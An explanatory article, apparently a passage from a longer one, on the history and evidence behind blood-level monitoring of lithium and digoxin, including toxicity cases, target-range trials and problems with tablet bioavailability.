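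He often skipped the drug after that, and relapsed. By March 1950 he was back on lithium, but he was frail and vomiting and had a slow heartbeat, and Cade stopped the lithium. The mania returned, and Cade judged it as great a danger to life as the drug. He restarted lithium on 12 May according to the card, though Fountoulakis gives the date as 3 May. By 19 May W.B. was barely conscious and had had three fits. He died on 23 May, and Cade recorded the main cause as poisoning by lithium salts.

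Nobody measured W.B.'s blood level, but his doses allow a rough estimate. Mogens Schou, the Danish doctor who later did most to establish lithium, gives the figures needed in *Lithium Prophylaxis*, a review from 1989. His hospital's patients averaged 0.68 mmol per litre on 23 mmol of lithium a day, which implies a clearance of about 34 litres a day. (Older sources use mEq/L, which for lithium is the same number.) If W.B. cleared lithium at that rate, and the citrate was the usual hydrated salt, his levels would have settled at about these values:

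| W.B.'s dose | Lithium per day | Expected level |
|---|---|---|
| 40 grains of citrate three times a day, 1948 | 83 mmol | 2.4 mmol/L |
| 5 grains of carbonate twice a day, 1948 | 18 mmol | 0.5 mmol/L |
| 20 grains of citrate three times a day, May 1950 | 41 mmol | 1.2 mmol/L |

The highest dose would have poisoned most people if Cade had continued it, but the dose W.B. went home on would be acceptable in a clinic today. W.B.'s last dose was high but wouldn't normally kill someone within two weeks. He was frail and may have cleared lithium much more slowly than Schou's patients, which a blood test could have shown.

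Cade stopped using lithium and tried salts of rubidium, cerium and strontium, but none of them worked. According to Lees, in *Lithium*, Cade temporarily banned lithium at the next hospital he ran. In later accounts he still described W.B. as a successful case, and he never published that lithium had killed him.

### Deaths from a salt substitute

Lithium already had a bad reputation in the United States. From 1948, companies sold lithium chloride, which tastes salty, as a salt substitute to people whose doctors had told them to avoid ordinary salt because of heart disease or high blood pressure. Time magazine reported in February 1949 that doctors in Cleveland had seen two deaths and five other illnesses, apparently from the product. The FDA had the substitutes removed from the market and told people to stop using them at once. According to Schioldann's *The lithium toxicity scare*, the agency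 also banned lithium until 1970.

These people had no set dose and could put as much lithium on their food as they liked. Psychiatric patients did have a set dose, but in 1950 an Australian doctor named Roberts reported that one of his two patients had died while taking lithium. He warned that the helpful dose was "dangerously close to the lethal dose". In *Early confirmations of Cade's discovery*, Schioldann mentions three deaths between Cade's report and the next large study.

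### Noack and Trautner measure the level

Charles Noack, a psychiatrist, and Edward Trautner, a physiologist at the University of Melbourne, carried out that study. They had access to a flame photometer, an instrument that sprays a sample into a flame and measures the colour and brightness of the light. Lithium glows red, and the more there is, the brighter the glow. A colleague, Victor Wynn, had raised the money to buy it for measuring sodium and potassium.

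Noack and Trautner started with Cade's doses, watched for signs of poisoning, and cut the dose or stopped the drug when they saw any. They also measured lithium in every patient's blood. In 1951 they reported on about 100 patients treated for between two weeks and more than a year. More than 30 had acute mania, and all but one improved. The average blood lithium level was about 1.0 mEq/L. Nobody died or had serious poisoning.

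It is hard to say how much the blood tests contributed to this result. Watching for symptoms and cutting the dose promptly may have been enough. Schioldann describes another Australian psychiatrist, Bernard Glesinger, who treated 104 patients this way in the early 1950s and saw no need to measure levels. A hundred patients are also too few to rule out an occasional death, since the true risk could be as high as 3% even if none of them died.

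Blood levels were a poor guide to which patients were being poisoned. The highest level Noack and Trautner found, 2.1 mEq/L, came from a patient with no signs of poisoning. Schou and his colleagues ran into the same problem in a 1954 trial of 38 manic patients, some of whom alternated between lithium and a placebo every two weeks. Lees reports that 14 clearly improved, 18 may have improved and 6 did not. The patients' blood levels ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 mEq/L, and Schou's team concluded that the level was an unreliable measure of the lithium in the tissues and no substitute for examining the patient.

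The loose match probably has several causes. Lithium acts in the brain, and a later scanning study found only a weak link between brain and blood levels. The early researchers may have drawn blood at different times after a dose. Because they cut the dose at the first sign of trouble, few patients would have stayed at a high level long enough for a pattern to emerge.

Even so, the blood level helps doctors find the right dose because it shows which patients clear lithium slowly. Doctors can then lower those patients' doses before any symptoms of toxicity appear.

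Many doctors doubted the need to measure blood levels. Samuel Gershon, who worked with Trautner, recalled that when they tried to get Cade to measure levels, he answered, "If you are a good clinician you don't need the machine." French doctors published several early studies of lithium without paying attention to blood levels, and its use in France then died out. A French team later attributed the decline to numerous deaths, while Schou suspected competition from the new antipsychotic drugs. A more precise flame photometer became available in 1958, and measurement spread in the following decade. In 1974 Schou wrote to Trautner that Trautner's work on blood levels had been of "primary importance" in making the treatment safe.

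### The 12-hour level and its target

Doctors now take the blood sample 12 hours after the last dose, usually in the morning after an evening tablet. By then most of the dose has moved from the blood into the tissues. If lithium's half-life is 24 hours, a sample taken four hours early will give a reading at least 12% too high. Taking the whole day's lithium at night also gives a 12-hour level about 17% higher than taking half in the morning and half at night, although the average level is the same.

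A guide published by MDedge, a website for doctors, recommends starting patients on 150 mg of lithium a day and raising the dose every two or three days until it reaches 600 mg. A week later, the doctor measures the blood level, aiming for 0.6 mEq/L. The level rises in proportion to the dose, so if the result is 0.48, a dose of 750 mg should reach the target. After each further change of dose, the doctor waits five to seven days before measuring again.

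Official blood-level targets for long-term lithium treatment overlap but differ. MDedge gives the range on American labels in 2002. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes the guidelines for England.

| Source | Long-term target, mmol/L |
|---|---|
| Schou, 1989 | 0.5 to 0.8 for most patients |
| American labels, 2002 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| American labels now | 0.8 to 1.0 |
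| NICE | 0.6 to 0.8 at first; 0.8 to 1.0 after a relapse on lithium |
| International Society for Bipolar Disorders, 2019 | 0.6 to 0.8, with 0.4 to 0.6 if side effects are a problem |

Doctors aim higher during an episode of mania. American labels used to give 1.0 to 1.5 for this and now give 0.8 to 1.2.

### What raises the level

A patient's level can rise sharply even if the dose stays the same. The kidneys remove almost all the lithium, and they handle it much like sodium. They filter it out of the blood and then take about 80% of it back:

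lithium clearance = filtration rate × (1 − share taken back)

Healthy kidneys filter about 170 litres a day and reabsorb about 80% of the filtered lithium, so lithium clearance is about 34 litres a day, in line with the figure from Schou's hospital. When the body is short of salt or water, the kidneys reabsorb more sodium, and more lithium with it. If they reabsorb 88% of the lithium instead of 80%, clearance falls to about 20 litres a day, and a blood level of 0.7 rises to nearly 1.2 on the same dose.

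Fever, vomiting, strict dieting and a sudden cut in salt can all raise the lithium level. So can several common medicines, including thiazide diuretics, ibuprofen and similar painkillers, and the blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors. The salt substitute was so dangerous because the people who used it ate little sodium, and many had weak kidneys or took diuretics, so they retained far more lithium than a healthy person would have. Poisoning can also make itself worse, because it causes vomiting and diarrhoea, which dehydrate the patient further.

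Schou and his colleagues recorded every case of lithium poisoning around the Danish city of Aarhus over nine years, during which patients took lithium for a total of about 4,900 years. Of the 24 cases, 15 were deliberate overdoses. Among the other nine, four patients had kept taking their usual dose through a fever, and one had been eating and drinking too little. Three had taken more than their doctor prescribed, and one doctor had prescribed too much.

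Schou took this as evidence that accidental poisoning is predictable and avoidable. But a routine blood test every few months would have missed most of these cases, because a fever can raise lithium levels within days. Patients need to know when to call their doctor, who can then measure them and pause the drug if necessary.

### The dispute over the best range

In the most influential trial of lithium levels, published in 1989, Alan Gelenberg and colleagues randomly assigned 94 patients who were stable on lithium to either a standard level of 0.8 to 1.0 mmol/L or a lower one of 0.4 to 0.6. In the low group 38% relapsed, compared with 13% in the standard group. The standard level caused more side effects, such as tremor and diarrhoea, but seemed worth the discomfort.

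However, most patients had entered the trial with levels of at least 0.6. When one of them joined the low group, the researchers replaced the 300 mg capsules with identical-looking 150 mg ones, which halved the dose at once. Other studies have found that patients who stop lithium abruptly face a high risk of mania, so the sudden drop may have caused relapses that a low level alone would not have.

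A later reanalysis supports this explanation. Once the researchers took each patient's earlier level into account, the assigned level no longer significantly predicted relapse. Patients who had been on a low level before the trial and stayed there did about as well as those who stayed on a higher one. But these groups were small, and nobody had planned the comparison in advance. Patients may also have been on higher levels because they needed them, in which case even a gradual cut could have led to relapse.

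The trial also left out levels between 0.6 and 0.8, the range several guidelines now recommend. In 1979 Schou's hospital cut its doses by about 30%, which lowered the average level from 0.85 to 0.68. Side effects became milder and less frequent, and Schou saw no notable loss of benefit. This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two periods without a control group, and Schou was lithium's leading advocate. A more recent study found no link between blood level and improvement over 24 weeks, but that is too short to show much about relapses that may be a year or more apart.

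The best level probably differs between patients. Schou thought that a change of only 0.1 or 0.2 could greatly affect how a patient felt, so a doctor may have to keep titrating within the official range.

### Slow harm to the thyroid and kidneys

A patient whose lithium level is always in range can still come to harm over the years. Schou's team followed 202 patients for up to six years and found that about 2 in 100 developed an underactive thyroid each year. Thyroid hormone tablets treat this well once doctors notice it, but it can look like a return of depression, and a doctor who mistakes one for the other may change the wrong drug. A blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) can tell the two apart.

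Doctors have found kidney damage harder to judge. In 1989 Schou wrote that lithium was not toxic to the kidneys, because more than 35 years of use had not produced one case of kidney failure that was certainly due to it, but later evidence contradicts him. In 2015 Brian Shine and colleagues analysed nearly three decades of laboratory records from Oxford and found that people on lithium developed moderate chronic kidney disease at about twice the rate of others. They also had more thyroid disease and more often had high blood calcium, a sign of overactive parathyroid glands. Some of the excess may arise because people on lithium have more blood tests, so doctors find more disease. But the risks were greater in patients with higher lithium levels, which suggests that the drug is partly responsible.

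A lower level may therefore slow the damage, but measuring the level won't reveal it, and good control can even hide it. Suppose a patient's lithium clearance falls by 30% over fifteen years. At each check the level is slightly up, so the doctor trims the dose and the level returns to 0.7. The results stay near 0.7 throughout, even though the patient ends up needing 30% less lithium because the kidneys are failing.

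To detect loss of kidney function, doctors measure creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. NICE recommends testing kidney function, thyroid function and calcium every six months. If the kidneys are getting worse, deciding whether to stop lithium is difficult, because lost kidney function may not return, but stopping the drug can bring back the illness.

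### Missed tests

Many patients don't get all the recommended tests. In 2010 Collins and colleagues reported an audit of 3,373 patients at 38 British mental health trusts. English guidance at the time was to test lithium levels every three months, and kidney and thyroid function every six. Among patients who had taken lithium for at least a year, 30% had their lithium levels tested as often as recommended, 55% their kidney function and 50% their thyroid function. Testing was better at the start of treatment, when more than four in five patients had both kidney and thyroid tests on record.

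The 30% figure makes practice look worse than it was, since a patient with three lithium tests in a year instead of four counted as a failure. NICE has since relaxed the rule, so lower-risk patients now need a lithium test only every six months after the first year. The gaps in kidney testing are more worrying, because a patient can lose much of their kidney function without feeling ill, whereas too high a lithium level may cause noticeable symptoms such as tremor, vomiting or confusion.

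In 2009 Britain's National Patient Safety Agency told health services to give patients on lithium a booklet for recording their blood test results, and asked pharmacists to check that the tests were up to date before dispensing more of the drug. Later audits found that testing had improved but still fell short of the standard.

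## Digoxin: how the target range was set and lowered

Doctors gave digitalis for almost two centuries before anyone could measure digoxin in patients' blood, whereas Noack and Trautner measured lithium about two years after psychiatrists began giving it. Without a blood test, doctors using digitalis watched for signs of poisoning, following rules that an English doctor, William Withering, had worked out partly by overdosing his first patients.

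### Withering's stopping rule

In 1775 Withering was asked about a secret family recipe for dropsy, a swelling with fluid often caused by heart failure. An old woman in Shropshire made the remedy from twenty or more herbs, and it caused violent vomiting and purging. Withering guessed that the active herb was foxglove. He tried foxglove on the poor people he advised, and it made them pass large amounts of urine.

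Withering's *An Account of the Foxglove and some of its Medical Uses* (1785) covers every case in which he prescribed the plant, including the failures. A 1785 review, also titled *An Account of the Fox Glove, and Some of Its Medical Uses*, gives the number of cases as 163. Other doctors also sent him cases, but he warned that most were "too much selected" to support general conclusions.

His early doses were much too large. Squill, another plant that increases urine, generally works best when it makes the patient feel sick, and he assumed that foxglove did too. He changed his rule as he saw more patients:

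1. Bring on the sickness and keep it going.
2. Give the drug until nausea starts and then stop, because the nausea will return by itself.
3. Stop when the urine flows or when sickness or purging begins, because the benefit often comes first.
4. Stop at the first effect on the kidneys, stomach, bowels or pulse, and leave enough time between doses for each to act.

Withering felt safe with the third rule for two or three years, until he saw patients whose pulse slowed alarmingly without any other warning. He also realised that a doctor could give a harmful amount before any sign appeared.

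Withering usually gave about four grains of dried foxglove leaf a day and found that nausea began after about thirty grains, which would take roughly a week. The long half-life of digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin found in purple foxglove, explains the delay. *“Cardiac glycosides”—quo vaditis?* (Fender, Klöcker and colleagues, 2024) gives that half-life as about 4 to 7 days, so on a steady dose the level would keep rising for three weeks or more.

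Doctors in Edinburgh ignored the signs in one patient. Her urine began to flow on the second day and her swelling began to subside on the third, but they then more than quadrupled the dose. On the fifth day she was sick and her pulse was down to 50. Two days later they ordered another large increase to bring the nausea back. Her pulse fell to 35, and she died on the sixteenth day.

Withering concluded that many of the patients in his book had received six to twelve times the dose they needed. By 1785 he suspected that two or three grains a day could clear dropsy gradually, without making the patient sick. Cardiologists didn't test low doses in large trials until the twenty-first century.

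### A test for billionths of a gram

In the 1960s, doctors still judged digoxin doses mainly by clinical signs. Smith and Haber's *Digoxin Intoxication* (1970) cites studies in which 7% to 20% of hospital patients on digitalis drugs had toxic effects on the heart. An irregular heartbeat could come from too much digoxin or from the heart disease itself, so a doctor might mistake poisoning for disease and give more digoxin.

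A blood test could help, but there is very little digoxin in the blood. A lithium level of 1 mmol/L is about 7,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL), whereas a typical digoxin level is about 1 ng/mL. The solution was the radioimmunoassay, which uses antibodies to pick out the drug:

1. Researchers attach digoxin to a protein and inject it into rabbits, which make antibodies that bind digoxin.
2. A technician mixes a fixed amount of antibody with the patient's serum and a fixed amount of radioactive digoxin.
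3. The patient's digoxin and the radioactive digoxin compete for places on the antibody. The more digoxin the patient has, the less of the radioactive kind binds.
4. Charcoal soaks up the unbound digoxin, and the technician measures the radioactivity still attached to the antibody.

Smith and Haber converted the radioactive count into a level with a straight line:

1 / count = a + b × digoxin level

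They found a and b by testing samples with known amounts of digoxin. The assay took about an hour and could detect 0.2 ng/mL, and repeat measurements of the same sample typically differed by 3% to 4%.

### Drawing the first range

To find out which levels were dangerous, Smith and Haber compared hospital patients with and without digoxin poisoning. They counted patients as poisoned if certain disturbances of heart rhythm went away after the patients stopped taking the drug. They also included two patients who died before this could happen. A third group had milder disturbances that digoxin might or might not have caused.

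| | No toxicity | Uncertain | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 131 | 48 | 48 |
| Average daily dose | 0.31 mg | 0.30 mg | 0.36 mg |
| Average level | 1.4 ng/mL | 1.9 ng/mL | 3.7 ng/mL |
| Severely raised blood urea, a sign of poor kidney function | 5% | 21% | 31% |

The groups took similar doses, so doctors could not have told from the dose alone who was in danger. The poisoned patients had worse kidney function on average, which helps explain their higher levels. Only 38% of them had symptoms outside the heart, such as nausea or disturbed vision, so doctors relying on Withering's stomach signs would also have missed most of them.

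A cutoff of 2.0 ng/mL separated patients with and without toxicity fairly well. About 90% of patients without toxicity were at or below it, and 87% of those with toxicity were above it. But the two groups overlapped between 1.6 and 3.0 ng/mL. All six patients who had toxicity at 2.0 ng/mL or less had coronary artery disease, and a heart with a poor blood supply may have a toxic reaction to less digoxin. Three of the six had also had a definite or probable heart attack, which could have disturbed their heart rhythm by itself. Four of the ten patients with levels above 2.0 ng/mL and no toxicity were taking drugs that suppress abnormal heart rhythms.

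How much a result above 2.0 means also depends on how common poisoning is. If p is the share of patients who are poisoned, then

share of high results that are poisonings = 0.87p / (0.87p + 0.10(1 − p))

If 7% to 20% of patients are poisoned, as hospitals found at the time, then between 40% and 69% of those above the cut-off are poisoned. So even a cut-off that separates the two groups well may have many patients above it who are not poisoned. The calculation also leaves out the uncertain patients, for whom doctors most need a test. Their levels ran from 0.8 to 4.4, and Smith and Haber concluded that doctors could use "no arbitrary level" to decide whether to continue the drug. They considered serious poisoning unlikely below 1.5 and very likely above 3.0, and judged the cases in between by the patient's condition.

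Doctors wanted a target range, and by the 1970s the accepted one was 0.8 to 2.0 ng/mL, according to Gona, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) in *Failure of current digoxin monitoring for toxicity*. Doctors couldn't easily judge digoxin levels without the assay. In *Prediction of serum concentrations of digoxin* (1982), physicians who guessed patients' levels were right for 77% of those in range, but couldn't reliably identify levels that were too high or too low.

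But this kind of comparison can't show how much digoxin a patient needs. The patients without toxicity had ordinary heart rhythms on the doses doctors then prescribed. Nobody had checked whether a level of 1.8 helped them more than 0.8, or whether it shortened their lives.

### The DIG trial and the lower range

The Digitalis Investigation Group (DIG) trial tested whether digoxin saves lives. *The effect of digoxin on mortality and morbidity* (1997) reports the main results. Researchers randomly assigned 6,800 patients to digoxin or a placebo and followed them for an average of 37 months. The patients' hearts pumped out 45% or less of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. This share, called the ejection fraction, is usually above 50% in a healthy heart.

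Death rates were almost identical, at 34.8% with digoxin and 35.1% with the placebo. However, 26.8% of the digoxin group were hospitalized for worsening heart failure, compared with 34.7% of the placebo group. As other drugs were shown to prolong life, American guidelines weakened their support for digoxin. They gave it their strongest recommendation in 2005, but by 2022 they said only that doctors might consider it.

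An average effect of zero could hide a benefit at low levels and harm at high ones. To check for this, Rathore and colleagues (2003), in *Association of serum digoxin concentration and outcomes in patients with heart failure*, grouped men in the trial by their digoxin level after one month. The hazard ratio in the last column compares each group's death rate with the placebo group's, adjusted for other differences between the patients. A ratio below 1 means the death rate was lower with digoxin.

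| Digoxin level | Men | Died | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 2,611 | 36.2% | 1 |
| 0.5–0.8 ng/mL | 572 | 29.9% | 0.80 (0.68–0.94) |
| 0.9–1.1 ng/mL | 322 | 38.8% | 0.89 (0.74–1.08) |
| 1.2 ng/mL or more | 277 | 48.0% | 1.16 (0.96–1.39) |

These results suggest that the old range was far too high, because a level of 1.5, near its middle, falls in the group with the most deaths.

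### Why sorting by level undoes the randomisation

Random assignment made the digoxin and placebo groups alike at the start, but patients with low and high digoxin levels could still differ from each other. Many people with high levels have weak kidneys, and people with both heart failure and weak kidneys tend to die sooner whether or not they take digoxin. The placebo group also includes people with weak kidneys, but it can't be divided by digoxin level because its patients didn't take the drug.

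Suppose digoxin had no effect on survival, and a third of patients had weak kidneys. Half of those patients die during the trial, compared with 29% of the others, so 36% die overall in both the digoxin and placebo groups. If the digoxin patients with weak kidneys all had high blood levels and the rest had low ones, deaths would be 50% in the high-level group and 29% in the low-level group. Compared with placebo, digoxin would seem to save 7 in 100 patients at low levels and kill 14 in 100 at high levels. Rathore and colleagues found unadjusted differences of 6 and 12 percentage points.

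Statistical adjustment can remove some of this bias. Before adjustment, men with levels of 1.2 or more were 33% more likely to die than men on the placebo. After adjustment, the excess was 16% and no longer statistically significant. Adjustment works only for differences that researchers measured well, so some of the remaining excess may also come from sicker patients. The low group may also look too good because the analysis left out men on digoxin with levels below 0.5, some of whom had probably been skipping tablets, but couldn't leave out similar men in the placebo group.

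Ahmed and colleagues (2006), in *Digoxin and reduction in mortality and hospitalization in heart failure*, repeated the analysis with 1,687 patients taking digoxin, including women and people with higher ejection fractions. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that levels of 0.5 to 0.9 were associated with fewer deaths (hazard ratio 0.77), while levels of 1.0 or more were associated with no difference in deaths. The reduction in hospital admissions was similar in both groups (hazard ratios 0.62 and 0.68).

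This is a good practical argument for the lower range even if high levels don't cause extra deaths. If 0.7 ng/mL keeps patients out of hospital as well as 1.4 does, the higher level adds only a risk of poisoning. There is also a plausible biological reason. Digoxin makes the heart beat more forcefully, but it also reduces the nerve signals that overstimulate a failing heart, and Fender and colleagues note that this second effect may occur at lower levels. But to be certain, researchers would have to assign patients at random to different target levels, as Gelenberg did with lithium.

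The recommended range for heart failure fell to about 0.5 to 0.9 ng/mL, but Gona and colleagues' hospital in Maryland still used 0.8 to 2.0 between 2019 and 2022. They reviewed 55 emergency visits in that period by patients with levels of 2.0 or more. Emergency staff hadn't recognised the poisoning in 31 of the visits. In 32, the patient had recently started another medicine, and there was no record that anyone had then checked the digoxin level.

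A low level doesn't rule out poisoning either. *Digoxin toxicity with therapeutic serum digoxin concentrations* (Graafsma, Cimic and colleagues, 2025) describes a 76-year-old man with a slow heartbeat and high potassium whose digoxin level was within the accepted range. Other factors, such as low blood potassium or magnesium, can make the heart more sensitive to the same amount of digoxin.

### The same problem in atrial fibrillation

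Doctors also use digoxin to slow the heart in atrial fibrillation. Several large observational studies found more deaths among patients who took it, but doctors often gave it to frail patients with low blood pressure who couldn't tolerate the alternatives, and these patients were already more likely to die.

*Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation* (Luca, Faur-Grigori and colleagues, 2025) describes two analyses of a trial called AFFIRM. One team found more deaths among patients taking digoxin. Another team matched each digoxin patient with a similar patient not taking it, and the excess disappeared. A nationwide study also linked digoxin to sepsis and to moving into a care institution. Digoxin is unlikely to cause either, so taking it was probably a sign of frailty.

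Luca and colleagues are less sceptical about blood levels. They write that ARISTOTLE, a trial of anticoagulants, established that digoxin's safety depends on its concentration. Patients in that trial with digoxin levels of 1.2 or more had a 56% higher risk of death. But nobody assigned those levels at random, so weak kidneys could explain the link, as in DIG. In a table in the same review, Luca and colleagues are more careful and write that a causal effect isn't definitively proven.

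The RATE-AF trial randomly assigned 160 patients to low-dose digoxin or the beta-blocker bisoprolol. Digoxin controlled resting heart rate about as well as bisoprolol, with fewer side effects, but the trial was far too small to settle whether either drug affects survival.

### Two trials of low levels

Two recent trials tested low levels of digitalis drugs in patients already receiving modern heart failure treatment. DIGIT-HF used digitoxin, which doesn't build up much when the kidneys fail because the body can remove it through the liver and gut. DECISION used digoxin.

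In *DIGitoxin to Improve ouTcomes in patients with advanced chronic Heart Failure (DIGIT‐HF)* (Bavendiek, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), everyone assigned to digitoxin started on 0.07 mg a day. The blood level takes three to four weeks to settle, so a central laboratory measured it after six. The dose went up to 0.1 mg if the level was below the target range of 10.5 to 23.6 nmol/L (about 8 to 18 ng/mL), and down to 0.05 mg if it was above. This range is far higher than the one for digoxin, mainly because most of the digitoxin in the blood is attached to proteins and inactive. Some placebo patients also had their dose changed at random, so that a change wouldn't reveal who was taking the drug.

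In DECISION, doctors chose a digoxin dose of 0.0625 to 0.125 mg a day based on each patient's age, kidney function and body size, aiming for a blood level of 0.5 to 0.9 ng/mL.

| | DIGIT-HF (2025) | DECISION (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,212 in Germany, Austria and Serbia | 1,001 in the Netherlands |
| Ejection fraction | 40% or less | 50% or less |
| Median follow-up | 36 months | 36.5 months |
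| Main outcome | Death from any cause or first hospital admission for heart failure | Cardiovascular deaths plus all admissions and urgent visits for heart failure |
| Result (95% confidence interval) | Hazard ratio 0.82 (0.69–0.98) | Rate ratio 0.81 (0.61–1.07) |

In DIGIT-HF, 39.5% of the digitoxin group died or were admitted to hospital for heart failure, compared with 44.1% of the placebo group, so digitoxin prevented this outcome in about one of every 22 patients treated. *Digitoxin in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, the main report of the trial, shows that neither deaths nor admissions fell significantly when counted separately. Serious adverse events affected 4.7% of patients on digitoxin and 2.8% of those on placebo.

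DECISION's result was not statistically significant, but it doesn't contradict DIGIT-HF, because the two estimates are almost the same and DECISION's is less precise. Saad and colleagues point out that its patients were less ill, so fewer of them had the events the trial counted. By the end, about a quarter of the digoxin patients and a fifth of the placebo patients had also stopped their tablets for reasons other than death. An analysis of patients while they were taking their tablets gave a statistically significant rate ratio of 0.66. But people who keep taking their tablets may differ from those who stop, so this comparison isn't fully randomised either.

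Saad and colleagues also describe an analysis that pooled both trials with DIG. Digitalis drugs reduced cardiovascular death or a first episode of worsening heart failure by 15%, but had no clear effect on deaths alone. Three-quarters of the 9,013 patients came from DIG, where many had levels above the new range, so the pooled result is weak evidence about which level is best.

The new trials compared low levels with a placebo, not with higher levels. They make it more likely that low levels help, but they don't show that 0.7 is safer than 1.4. The American College of Cardiology's *Adding Another Digit to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy For Heart Failure?* (2025) cautions that the benefit in DIGIT-HF may not fully apply to digoxin, because that trial tested digitoxin, which behaves differently in the body.

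### What happened when patients stopped

At the end of DECISION, 288 patients were still taking digoxin and 299 the placebo. All of them stopped at once, and for six weeks neither they nor their doctors knew which they had been taking. *Blinded withdrawal of randomized treatment with low-dose digoxin or placebo* (van der Meer, van Veldhuisen and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 hospital admissions and 2 urgent visits for heart failure among the patients who stopped digoxin, compared with one admission and one cardiovascular death in the placebo group.

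The 14 events occurred in only ten patients, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The rate was about seven times the placebo group's, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 35. The researchers had planned the comparison in advance but had no formal statistical plan for it. Older trials also found that patients got worse after stopping digoxin, though those patients had higher digoxin levels and the trials predated most of today's heart-failure drugs.

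If the patients had only lost digoxin's benefit, their risk should have risen to about the placebo group's level, and they would have had about two events in six weeks instead of the fourteen that occurred. One explanation is that the body adapts to digoxin and reacts badly when it is withdrawn. Another is that digoxin had been keeping some very fragile patients stable, while similar patients in the placebo group had already died or left the trial.

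The other measurements are more consistent with a simple loss of benefit. After patients stopped digoxin, their heart rate and NT-proBNP rose and their blood pressure fell, on average moving closer to the placebo group's values without overshooting them. Ten patients are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Stopping digoxin can be risky even for a patient who seems to be getting little from it. Patients who stop lithium abruptly face a similar danger. DECISION didn't test whether reducing digoxin gradually would be safer, and its results don't apply to patients with digoxin poisoning, who have to stop the drug.

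## Keeping the product constant

A patient who takes digoxin as prescribed can still absorb less of it if the pharmacy supplies tablets that dissolve poorly. The label gives the amount of drug in a tablet, but the share that reaches the bloodstream, called F, depends on the filler, the size of the drug particles and the manufacturing process. A doctor who titrates doesn't need to know F, because raising the dose until the blood level is right accounts for it. But if F later changes, the blood level changes too, even though the dose in milligrams stays the same. A titrated dose is therefore valid only for the product used to titrate it.

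### The phenytoin poisonings in Australia

In 1968 and 1969, many people with epilepsy in Australia were poisoned by phenytoin. *Outbreak of anticonvulsant intoxication in an Australian city* (Tyrer, Eadie and colleagues, 1970) found that all the affected patients studied in Brisbane were taking the same brand. Blood levels were above the target range in 87% of them, and a lower dose relieved the symptoms in every patient. Several months before the outbreak, the manufacturer had changed the filler in the capsules from calcium sulphate to lactose. Birkett (2003) notes in *Generics* that the capsules were the original brand, so a switch to a generic did not cause the outbreak.

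The lactose wasn't poisonous, but the old filler had kept some of the phenytoin from being absorbed, and doctors had unknowingly set doses that made up for the loss. In 1972 Bochner and colleagues reported that almost a quarter of the phenytoin in the old capsules had become less soluble before patients swallowed it.

A loss of that size matters a great deal because the enzymes that remove phenytoin saturate. If a quarter of each old capsule went unabsorbed, the patient described earlier, with a Vmax of 490 mg a day and a Km of 4 mg/L, would absorb about 338 mg of a 450 mg daily dose and have a level of about 9 mg/L. With the new capsules, the patient would absorb all 450 mg, a third more, and the level would climb over several months to 45 mg/L.

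In *Are Excipients Inert?*, Silva, Davies and Löbenberg (2018) kept dry mixtures of phenytoin and calcium sulphate at 40°C for at least three days and saw no reaction. When they added water to calcium sulphate and phenytoin sodium, the salt used in many capsules, the two reacted and formed crystals. The old capsules may have absorbed moisture from the air, or the reaction may have happened in the gut. Silva and colleagues also found that lactose reacts with phenytoin sodium in water and turns it brown, though nobody knows whether this affects patients.

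Tyrer and Eadie later helped with a study led by Appleton, *Blood Phenytoin Concentrations Produced by Ingestion of Three Different Phenytoin Preparations*, which compared three other brands by giving the same patients each one in turn. The brands were generally equivalent, but not for every patient.

### Digoxin tablets that didn't dissolve

In April 1970 the FDA began testing the digoxin tablets sold in the United States, and by November there had been 79 recalls. The agency thought the problem was potency, meaning that some tablets contained too much or too little digoxin.

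John Lindenbaum and colleagues had meanwhile noticed that several patients had low digoxin levels despite unusually large doses. They gave healthy volunteers tablets from four batches on sale and published the results in December 1971. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Drug Bioequivalence* (1974), a report to the US Congress, describes peak levels that differed by up to sevenfold after a single dose. Even batches from the same manufacturer differed.

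The FDA again suspected potency. Its account in the Federal Register (1974) describes tests on the two batches that had given low blood levels. In one, the content varied from 76% to 152% of the labelled amount, which fitted the agency's explanation. The agency couldn't at first find enough tablets from the other batch to test. When it did, their content met the official standard, which meant that much of the digoxin in them wasn't reaching the blood.

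British patients had the same problem. *Studies on the Bioavailability of Digoxin* (Shaw, 1982) describes a patient at a London hospital whose digoxin was poorly absorbed. Switching to another brand, Lanoxin, raised the blood level. Grinding the original tablets to a fine powder raised it further.

Lanoxin itself had changed twice. A new production method in 1969 had probably halved the amount that patients absorbed. In 1972 the manufacturer announced that another change, made a few weeks earlier, had doubled it. Shaw compared tablets made before and after the 1972 change and found that the newer ones increased absorption by 70% on average and raised some patients' levels several-fold. With the average increase, a patient titrated to 1.2 ng/mL would have ended up at about 2.0 ng/mL. Smith and Haber had found most of their poisoned patients above that cutoff.

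Both versions passed the British test of the time, which measured how quickly a tablet broke apart. But a tablet can break into pieces that dissolve slowly. Across seven brands, Shaw found a close correlation (0.88) between patients' average blood levels and the share of the digoxin that dissolved within 30 minutes in the laboratory. Particle size was part of the reason. Finely milled digoxin powder gave higher blood levels than coarse powder.

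### How regulators responded

Because dissolution predicted blood levels, regulators could check each batch without giving it to volunteers. In January 1974 the FDA issued a rule that took effect the same day. FDA's *Digoxin Products for Oral Use* (2000) recounts that the agency would certify digoxin tablets using a dissolution test, and that manufacturers had to recall any batch already on sale that failed. The rule also called for absorption tests in people as part of applications to sell the drug, but the FDA soon suspended the deadline for those applications and didn't lift the suspension until 2000. The British Pharmacopoeia, which sets standards for medicines in the United Kingdom, later required at least 80% of the digoxin in a tablet to dissolve within an hour.

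The dosing instructions on American labels suited the older, poorly absorbed tablets, so a doctor who followed them with the better-absorbed tablets could give too much. The FDA revised the labels in 1976, but manufacturers could still change a product without warning. *An outbreak of digoxin intoxication* (1977) reports poisonings that began this way.

The Office of Technology Assessment's expert panel concluded that existing standards didn't ensure equal absorption, and that studies had already found differences between products for about twenty drugs. The panel thought testing every product in people was neither feasible nor desirable. It recommended concentrating on drugs for which a difference would matter, such as those with a narrow margin. It also called for an official list of interchangeable products. The FDA now publishes one, the Orange Book.

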